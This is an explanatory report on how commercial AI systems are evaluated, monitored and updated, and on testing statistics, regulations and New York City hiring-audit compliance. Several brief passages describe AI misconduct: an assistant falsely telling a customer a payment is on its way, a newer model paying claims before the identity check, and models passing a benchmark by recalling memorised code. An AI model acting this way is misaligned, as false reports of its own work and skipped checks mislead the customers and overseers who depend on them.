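# How commercial AI systems are tested, monitored and changed, compared with what is documented

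## What do testing, monitoring and change control involve?

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it reaches real users, and includes testing each new version. Monitoring means measuring the system's inputs, outputs and results while people use it. Change management means the rules for proposing, testing, approving, recording and reversing changes to the live system. Guidelines recommend all three for companies that sell or use AI systems, and laws require them for some products. Each activity can leave records, and outsiders usually learn of the activity only through those records, so it is easy to confuse the two.

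The terms used for testing and monitoring AI are still unsettled, so two companies that both report "validating" a model may have done quite different things. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* and was still inviting comments on what "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification" mean for AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), based on three workshops held for NIST and a review of 87 papers, describes both best practice and common terminology for monitoring as nascent.

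### Developer, builder and deployer

As a hypothetical example, a home insurer wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about claims, asks for missing documents and pays small claims without a human handler. Three companies take part. The developer trains the underlying language model and sells access to it. The builder, a software firm, uses the model to make the claims assistant. The insurer is the deployer, the company that uses the product with its own customers. An insurer with its own engineers could be both builder and deployer, but each role would involve the same work.

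The developer tests the model first, using standard question sets on topics such as factual accuracy or social bias. It publishes some of the results in a model card or system card, a document that describes a model or product, its tests and its limits. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who make products from language models, calls this model-level evaluation. Product-level evaluation covers everything the customer encounters, including the interface and the workflow, in the setting where people use the product.

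The builder writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's text. The builder also adds a harness, ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and permissions. In the claims assistant, the harness looks up the customer's policy, checks identity and can issue payments of up to 500 euros. None of this exists when the developer tests the model. A model with excellent accuracy scores will still give a wrong answer if the harness fetches last year's policy. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise concludes that evaluating an agent, a system that acts through tools, means evaluating the harness and the model together.

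*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how far model-level results carry over when a model runs inside a harness. It tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, on matters such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both directly and inside three kinds of harness, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the harnesses changed the average score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, which splits a task into parts and sends them to separate calls of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some individual models' scores changed much more than the average. On the same sycophancy questions, the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

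Part of the fall comes from how the models were measured. When the harness split up the questions, it dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the pieces. Gringras found that switching from multiple choice to open answers, along with the scoring method, shifts results by about 5 to 20 points on its own. So the models had not necessarily become less safe. A builder still has reason to worry, because a model's score without a harness did not predict its score in one. It was too high for some models and too low for others. None of these harnesses included an insurer's documents or a payment tool, so the experiment does not show how large the gap would be for a claims assistant.

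The builder's own tests also leave a gap, because they may have used sample policies from another company, while this insurer has customers who write in two languages and old contracts with unusual flood exclusions. The insurer therefore needs local validation, which means testing a bought system on the buyer's own data before relying on it. It could run a few hundred closed claims through the assistant and compare the results with its handlers' decisions. A signed validation report would document the test.

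Information passes poorly along this chain. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work finding that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and tells them. In the other direction, workshop participants complained that they could not see what outside applications did with their data.

### Testing before launch

Guides disagree about when formal testing should begin. Anthropic recommends starting early with a small set of cases, because a team that waits must infer its success criteria from a live system. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, which covers coding agents, advises developers to rely at first on instinct and their own use of the agent, and to build evaluations in a second phase.

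The builder eventually has to write down what the assistant should achieve. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish between what a team wants to assess (such as correct advice on coverage), how it measures this, and what level counts as good enough. An acceptance criterion is a level, set in advance, that the system must reach before release. The builder and the insurer might agree that the assistant's coverage decisions must match a senior handler's in 97 out of 100 cases, and that no test may end in a payment above the limit. Without a criterion, scores give a team little basis for a decision. One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness (the degree to which answers rest on the retrieved documents) and whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, but nobody would answer.

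The builder then assembles a test set, a fixed collection of inputs with known good answers or scoring rules. Anthropic calls one attempt at a case a trial and the scoring logic a grader. In its example, which is close to the claims assistant, a frustrated customer wants a refund. Some graders check in the system whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within 100 dollars and processed it. Another language model assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Checking the final state of the system matters because an assistant can write "your payment is on its way" when the payment system holds no such payment.

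Unlike most ordinary software, a language model can give different outputs for the same input, so a test that passes once may fail the next time even if nobody has changed anything. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. The output can vary even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (LLM stands for large language model), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City".

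The answers vary because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles requests in groups, and the size of each group, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. The engineers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower, and on a smaller model, a workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42. A builder that buys access to someone else's model cannot make this repair and has to plan for variation.

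An AI system's outputs can vary without being wrong. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of a program per experiment at temperature 0, and every version was correct. Differences in wording are also harmless if every answer says that a policy covers burst pipes, but not if one denies it. Testers therefore run each case several times. For products where customers expect a right answer every time, Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row.

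Testing is also harder when a question has no agreed answer. A grader can check against the policy whether the insurer covers a burst pipe, but not whether a letter refusing a flood claim is considerate enough. In the study by van der Maden and colleagues, one team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman who found it patronising, which had not occurred to anyone on the team. Builders can use expert reviewers for such judgements, or a second model with written scoring rules, whose judgements someone should compare with those of human experts. Graders also make mistakes on questions that have a definite answer. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark. A researcher at Anthropic then noticed, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

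For this stage, the builder should be able to produce the test set, the exact versions of the model, prompt and harness, the trial transcripts, the scores, and a dated decision to release.

### Watching the live system

If the insurer starts by giving the assistant a tenth of new claims, Rao and colleagues would already call that deployment, which for them includes any period of at least partial working operation. They count any kind of measurement from then on as monitoring, and sort it into six categories that range from whether the system still works as intended to security, legal compliance and effects on society. For the claims assistant, the builder would track response times and failed look-ups. The insurer's staff would reread a sample of conversations, count complaints and compare payments with what a handler would have paid. These activities produce logs, review sheets and incident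 reports.

AI systems need monitoring in use, however much they were tested beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI risks, describes an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and tests cannot anticipate every failure because the range of possible uses is too wide. It cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses.

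Failures of this kind are also hard to notice. A fault in an ordinary program often causes a crash or an error message, but if the insurer stops covering slow leaks in March and nobody updates the documents the assistant consults, the assistant will keep telling customers that slow leaks are covered. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, warn that a model's performance can decline without any obvious failure while processor and memory readings stay normal.

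Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. A storm that fills the inbox with roof claims changes the data, and a statistical comparison of old and new messages could detect the change. The new rule on leaks changes the correct answers, but the customers' questions look the same, so someone has to check the assistant's replies against the current policy. Anthropic says monitoring has weaknesses, including that there are no known right answers and that problems reach users before the company hears of them.

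### The first update

A live assistant can change when the builder edits the system prompt or raises the payment limit, when the insurer rewrites its policies, or when the developer replaces the model. The builder will not always know about a new model, because developers update models often and, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), sometimes without explicit versioning.

In the invented case, the developer announces a newer model four months after launch, and the builder wants to switch. An engineer writes a proposal that names both versions and gives the reason for the change. The builder then runs its regression tests, which it repeats after each change to check whether anything that worked has broken. Anthropic distinguishes these from capability tests, which target things the system cannot yet do well and should begin with a low pass rate. A regression suite should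 pass almost completely, so any drop points to a fault. The developers at Google likewise value such a suite more for the confidence that a new prompt, tool or model has done no damage than for detecting a 2% gain.

The newer model writes clearer letters and scores higher overall, but in a few trials it issues a payment before the identity check. The builder adds a hard block to the harness and runs the suite again. The insurer repeats its local validation because the builder's test set contains none of the insurer's old contracts. A claims manager approves the switch, and the builder keeps the previous version ready for two weeks in case it has to switch back. A change ticket should record the versions, the results, the approver's name and the date.

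Software can enforce part of the procedure. Nirujan and colleagues describe release pipelines that automatically block an update if the model misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin. They also found that many of the studies propose designs or prototypes but fewer test them in realistic production settings, so this literature is weak evidence of what companies ordinarily do.

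### Practice and record

Any of these steps can happen without leaving a record, and a record can exist without the step.

| | Documented | Not documented |
|---|---|---|
| **Done** | The builder runs its test set on every version and stores the transcripts and scores. | A designer tries forty awkward claims on the evening before launch, corrects the prompt and writes nothing down. |
| **Not done** | The insurer's procedure requires a monthly review of conversations. Someone ticks the box each month and opens none of them. | An engineer changes the system prompt on a Friday afternoon, with no test and no ticket. |

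Missing documentation does not prove that the work was not done. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed in early 2025, 12 described starting with "vibe checks", informal trials in which they judge the system by feel, but only 6 described documenting their methods for later use. Someone who read only the files could easily conclude that some of these teams had done no testing. Informal work can also be painstaking. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for one character after another and marked the results in a huge spreadsheet, but still described the verdict as based on vibes.

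The developer's model card is probably the only record in the insurer's case that the public would see. If the card omits a test, the developer may have skipped it, or may have run it and not published the result.

A document does not prove that anyone did the work it describes. A written procedure describes what a company intends to do, and a completed checklist shows only that somebody filled it in. Time-stamped transcripts tied to a particular model version are better evidence, because they are hard to produce without running the test. But they show only that the test ran. If the test set has no claims under the old contracts, the flood exclusions remain untested even if the log is complete and genuine.

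Skipped or unrecorded work is the hardest for outsiders to detect. One interviewee told van der Maden and colleagues that some teams "launch without evaluating", which no archive of test reports would have revealed. But interviews depend on people's accounts of their own work, and the researchers recruited these participants through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, so the sample may lean towards people already interested in evaluation.

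## How much testing would be enough?

How much testing a system needs depends on how often it can be allowed to fail and how much harm a failure would do. Given a tolerable failure rate, simple statistics give the number of test cases needed. Comparing that number with the number a company ran shows whether its tests could have supported its decision to release the system.

### What a clean test run shows

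Suppose the builder of the insurer's claims assistant runs 50 test claims and finds no errors. The assistant may still fail on claims that the test did not include. If its true failure rate is p, it passes any one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

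(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 50 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, and after 300 it could still be about 1%. At 10,000 claims a month, a 1% failure rate means 100 mistakes a month.

Drug regulators rely on the same rule. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials may still exist, and 3/n gives the upper limit on its risk. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 20 of the builder's 300 claims fall under old contracts, the failure rate on those contracts could still be about 14% even if the test finds no failures.

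The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the claims the assistant will receive. Running one claim 300 times mostly shows how the assistant handles that claim.

A test with a few errors leaves similar uncertainty. If the assistant matches a senior handler in 97 of 100 test cases, the level the builder and the insurer agreed on, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 91.5% to 99.4%, again with 95% confidence.

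### Detecting a decline after an update

Comparing two versions takes many more cases. Suppose the current version is right 95% of the time, and the builder wants to know if an update lowers this to 92%. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the standard formula. If results on the two versions are uncorrelated, as when each gets its own cases, the number needed per version is:

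n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / (0.95 − 0.92)² ≈ 1,055

The first bracket depends on the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The second measures how much the scores vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the fall in accuracy, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many cases. With 100 cases per version, accuracy would have to drop to about 83% for the builder to have an 80% chance of noticing.

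Testing both versions on the same cases usually reduces the number of cases needed. Claims that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't help to tell the versions apart. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends McNemar's test, a method from 1947 that counts only the cases on which the versions disagree. For example, the old version might get 950 of 1,000 claims right and the new one 920. If the new version fails on 40 claims that the old one got right and fixes 10 that it got wrong, they disagree on 50 claims. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that bad for the new one would occur about once in 80,000 times.

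In 40 comparisons of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction depends on how strongly the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. If their results are unrelated, each version still has to answer about 1,055 cases. Even MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, was too small to reliably detect 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring ranks among its ten best models. The number rose to 6 after Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject.

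### Errors over many steps

A claims assistant identifies the customer, finds the policy, reads the documents, decides on coverage and then pays. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the steps fail independently, a ten-step process succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. For the whole process to succeed 99% of the time, each step would need to succeed 99.9% of the time. By the rule of three, showing that for a single step would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

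Real agents do not follow this formula closely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In one simulated vending business it describes, most runs by capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs that derailed, and those rarely recovered. An error can also affect later steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model read the full logs of 95 failed runs and trace each failure to its original error. The median original error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

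*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models can also correct their own mistakes, which makes the simple formula too pessimistic. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a way to finish very long tasks by splitting them into the smallest possible pieces. Many companies take the simpler precaution of keeping runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68% of the deployed agents in a 2025 survey ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Multiplying step scores can give an estimate that is too high or too low, so the builder should also test whole claims from start to finish.

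### Right once or right every time

Ordinary benchmark scores give the chance of a correct answer on one attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the score falls when a model has to be right every time. The researchers, all at Google, wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of several leading models had failed it at least once in four attempts. For each question they wrote variants that changed names, order or layout but needed the same reasoning, and they called a question and its variants a family. They then kept a family only if at least three out of four people had answered its original question correctly without tools. After further quality checks, 544 questions remained, in 136 families of four.

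Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models were also larger on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

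If all 16 attempts had been independent, a model with 97% accuracy would have passed only about 61% of the families. The real figure was higher because a model that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. But failing one question only weakly predicted failing others in the same family. For a builder, repeating a test claim several times is therefore no substitute for rewording it.

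Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had already answered incorrectly, so these percentages do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which would matter more for an assistant that examines photographs of a damaged roof than for one that only reads letters. Individuals got 90.8% of the original questions right, but this does not show that people are more consistent than models, because each person tried a question only once and never tried the variants.

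### Problems that more test cases cannot fix

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't help when the test cases differ from real work, as they often do. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 94 test tasks with seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. One company first said it needed to convert Word documents into a structured data format. Later meetings showed that the work required a chain of four kinds of reasoning about the timing of visits in a clinical trial, which a test based on the first description would have missed. Scores on the AlphaEval tasks also varied between products, as in Gringras's experiment with harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in one commercial agent product and 53 in another. Hospitals had a similar problem with a widely used model for predicting sepsis.

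Answers can also leak into a model's training data. According to *The Horizon Gap*, models sometimes solve tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, by recalling memorised code. Adding more questions from the same public source would not fix this. To prevent such leaks, Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private. An insurer's closed claims are safer than public questions if nobody has used them to train or adjust the assistant.

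Graders also make mistakes. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether patients' cases involved an adverse event. The average reviewer recognised an estimated 65% of true events, with estimates for individual reviewers ranging from about 6% to 93%. If the insurer's graders also caught 65% of errors, 300 claims with no recorded failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, instead of 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical studies that report "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

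Automatic scoring can mark wrong answers right and right answers wrong. One benchmark for customer-service agents counted empty responses as successes, according to *The Horizon Gap*. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a second model reviewed the answers that the grading model had marked wrong and flagged about 3% of them as possibly defensible. That audit did not check for wrong answers marked right, which are more dangerous when a company is deciding whether to release a system.

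Rare, severe harms are the hardest to test for. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate counts a formatting error and a deleted file alike, so they leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score and report them separately. Their paper cites an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. For harms this rare, a builder has to limit what the system can do. A hard cap on payments in the harness, which ordinary software tests can check, protects far better against a million-euro payment than any number of sample conversations.

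### Matching the amount of testing to the risk

It would be wasteful to demand 3,000 test cases for every chatbot that suggests a subject line for an email. A company can start from the failure rate it could tolerate, and divide 3 by that rate to find how many clean tests it needs. For the claims assistant, the results might look like this:

| Task | Consequence of an error | Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
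|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter for a handler to read | The handler corrects it | 6% | 50 |
| Pay small claims unaided | The insurer loses up to 500 euros and may recover it | 1% | 300 |
| Refuse claims unaided | A customer goes without money owed and may never appeal | 0.1% | 3,000 |

The rates are judgements, and another insurer could defend different ones. The table ranks refusals above payments because refusals are harder to reverse. The insurer can find a mistaken payment in its own accounts, but a customer who wrongly believes that a policy excludes flood damage may give up.

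Human checking reduces the number of tests needed only to the extent that the checkers catch errors. If handlers notice 65% of the assistant's mistakes, a 3% failure rate becomes about 1% in the letters customers receive, so 100 clean tests would give roughly the same assurance as 300 without a check. If handlers approve everything, the check doesn't reduce the number of tests at all. The insurer would have to measure the catch rate, for instance by slipping known errors into the handlers' queue.

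A weakness of proportionality is that the company usually rates its own risks. It saves money by calling a use low-risk, while customers bear much of the harm if that rating is wrong. If the company writes down the failure rate it will tolerate, and why, before testing, others can at least dispute it. Proportionality still seems better than requiring the same number of tests for every system, which would be too many for one that drafts letters or too few for one that refuses claims.

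### What a limited release can replace

Some of the evidence can come from real use. If the insurer starts with a staged release and gives the assistant a tenth of new claims, those claims include the unusual contracts and badly photographed documents that a test set tends to lack. The other nine tenths provide a comparison. Pan and colleagues describe teams that limit the damage during this period by releasing first to their own employees, allowing an agent to read but not change data, or having an expert approve each action. Many of the teams they interviewed relied on live comparisons and monitoring instead of a fixed test set.

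Medicine has long combined trials with monitoring after approval. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller already on the market. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. Because patients also develop liver problems for other reasons, the researchers expected some cases and added a comparison group of similar size. But a drug enters such a study only after passing earlier trials.

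In a limited release, only the cases somebody checks count as tests. If the assistant handles 1,000 live claims in a month and staff reread all of them without finding a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 0.3%. If they reread a random 100 and find none, it is 3%. Complaints are a poor substitute for checking, because customers who do not know that an answer was wrong have no reason to complain. Guidance for drug companies similarly advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

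Evidence of errors can also arrive late. Pan and colleagues found that teams with AI insurance agents learned of errors only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or slow approvals for patients. By then the assistant may have repeated the same mistake hundreds of times. Limited release therefore suits errors that show up quickly and that the company can correct. For wrongful refusals, the insurer could run the assistant on live claims but keep its decisions hidden while handlers decide as before. This would test it on realistic cases without exposing customers to its mistakes. Either way, the count applies only to the version that staff checked. After a change of model or prompt, the insurer can reuse the old claims as test cases but cannot assume that the old failure rate still holds.

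## What do laws and guidelines require, and do companies comply?

Under the main laws and official guidelines, companies should set limits on the errors they will tolerate, test against those limits, monitor the live system, control changes and keep records. Companies choose the limits themselves. An insurer that decides it can tolerate one wrongful refusal in a thousand, for example, will find almost nothing in these texts to compare that figure with. Evidence on whether companies comply is patchy. Most of it comes from a New York City law on hiring software, reviews of Australian financial firms, and a US case about facial recognition in shops.

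### Four sets of requirements

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (the setting and its risks), measure (testing) and manage (acting on the results). A company that follows it tests a system under conditions similar to those of actual use, documents the tests, and keeps measuring after release. It also writes a monitoring plan that covers incidents, changes and taking the system out of service. The company decides and records how much risk to accept.

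The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is also voluntary, but an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. Like older standards for quality or information security, it describes a management system in which the company sets policies, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An annex lists controls, including verification and validation, monitoring in operation, technical documentation and event logs, and a company has to justify leaving any of them out. Certification covers how a company organises its work, so it gives little information about any one product. The builder of the claims assistant could be certified even if the assistant got a fifth of its coverage decisions wrong, as long as the builder had measured the error rate and dealt with it as its own procedures require.

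The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies that break it can be fined. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. The high-risk list also covers pricing models for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. These duties therefore probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's assistant, even though it helps decide whether a family is paid after a flood.

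For a high-risk system, most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance, which amount to an acceptance criterion. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years, including test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The system must log events automatically, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. After release, the provider must have a plan for collecting performance data and must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days.

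An update triggers further duties if it is a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider then needs a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements that many providers carry out themselves. A deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. If a builder replaces the language model inside a hiring tool and had not planned for this in its original assessment, it has to decide whether the new model affects compliance, which it can hardly know without repeating its tests. In practice, the rule therefore calls for regression testing, although the Act doesn't use the term.

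None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Uses such as employment, education and credit assessment now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards specifying the duties were late. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias among the changes. Auditors of hiring tools in New York have often lacked such data.

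US banks have had guidance on models for much longer. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, called for banks to validate their models and review each one at least once a year. In April 2026 three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the main ideas. Validation normally comes before first use. A bank that needs a model urgently can start sooner, but should then limit the model's use or watch it more closely. Banks should compare a model's outputs with what later happened, for instance whether borrowers repaid. They should also validate vendors' models, even when the vendor won't disclose the code. The guidance also includes "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's makers and have enough standing to get the model changed.

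The new guidance has much less force than these principles suggest. It no longer calls for an annual review, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for it. The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical credit-scoring model but would not cover an assistant like the insurer's, which is harder to test.

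The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, may go further. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, though such a request creates no new duties. By mid-2026, regulators were also paying closer attention to lenders' AI, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

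| | Legal force | Testing | Monitoring | Changes | Records | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary | In conditions like those of real use | Plan for the live system | Part of the monitoring plan | Tests and accepted risk | The company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with optional certification | Verification and validation | During operation | Company controls planned changes | Technical documentation, event logs | The company |
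| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Against thresholds fixed beforehand | Plan, plus incident reports | New assessment after a substantial modification | Signed test reports, automatic logs | The provider, which must declare it |
| US bank guidance | Not enforceable | Validation, normally before first use | Outputs compared with outcomes | Affect how often to validate | Model inventory, documentation | The bank |

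All four set a process but not a level of performance. The EU Act comes closest, requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider chooses but must declare in the instructions for use. A deployer can then check the declared figure against its own cases.

Lawmakers have reason to leave the level open, since no single failure rate could suit exam marking, credit scoring and border control, just as no single number of tests could suit every task of the claims assistant. Rules for assessing products one at a time can be more specific, as those for medical devices are. Laws on the developers of the most powerful models mostly require them to publish and follow their own safety plans. The weakness of a process rule is that a company can comply fully by setting itself an easy target and meeting it.

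### A hiring law that requires a number

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants. The law sets no pass mark for the test. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

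The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the men's selection rate is 0.5, the women's is 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply with it and still risk a discrimination claim under another law.

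To find out how many employers complied, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the documents, as a job seeker would. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the results and then wrote to the employers in case they had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

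The compliance rate can't be calculated from these figures, because it should count only employers that used a covered tool, and nobody outside the companies knows how many did. Counting all 391 employers gives a rate of about 5%. If only 20 of them used a covered tool, 18 reports would mean 90% compliance, and if 200 did, it would be 9%. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an investigator finds no record and cannot tell whether the company broke the law or was exempt from it.

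The law's definition causes the problem, because city rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives a tool's score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% would normally be exempt. If it swaps the two weights, the law applies, although the software is the same and applicants notice no difference. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to show anyone their reasoning. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC’s AI bias audit law* advises that employers can properly consider themselves exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role.

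When no report can be found, the employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or commissioned an audit and withheld the results. Employers can also lawfully send notices by email or post, which the students would not have seen. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were surely right, but the researchers could not determine which. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about retail or warehouse jobs.

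Employers also have a reason to keep unfavourable results private, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant who sues for discrimination. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below that level. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This pattern is consistent with employers hiding bad results, but it does not prove that they do.

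Under the EU Act, by contrast, a provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list does not count as high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document that decision and show it to the authorities on request. The provider can still judge wrongly, but a regulator can check the documentation. New York State lawmakers have proposed closing the gap in the city's rules with broader definitions and a right for applicants to sue.

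### What the published audits contain

A published audit may still reveal little about how a tool treats applicants. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because an audit with dozens of ratios is counted here if just one is low, and the later collection was also much larger.

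The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used it instead of measuring real hiring. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Auditors may also pool real data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

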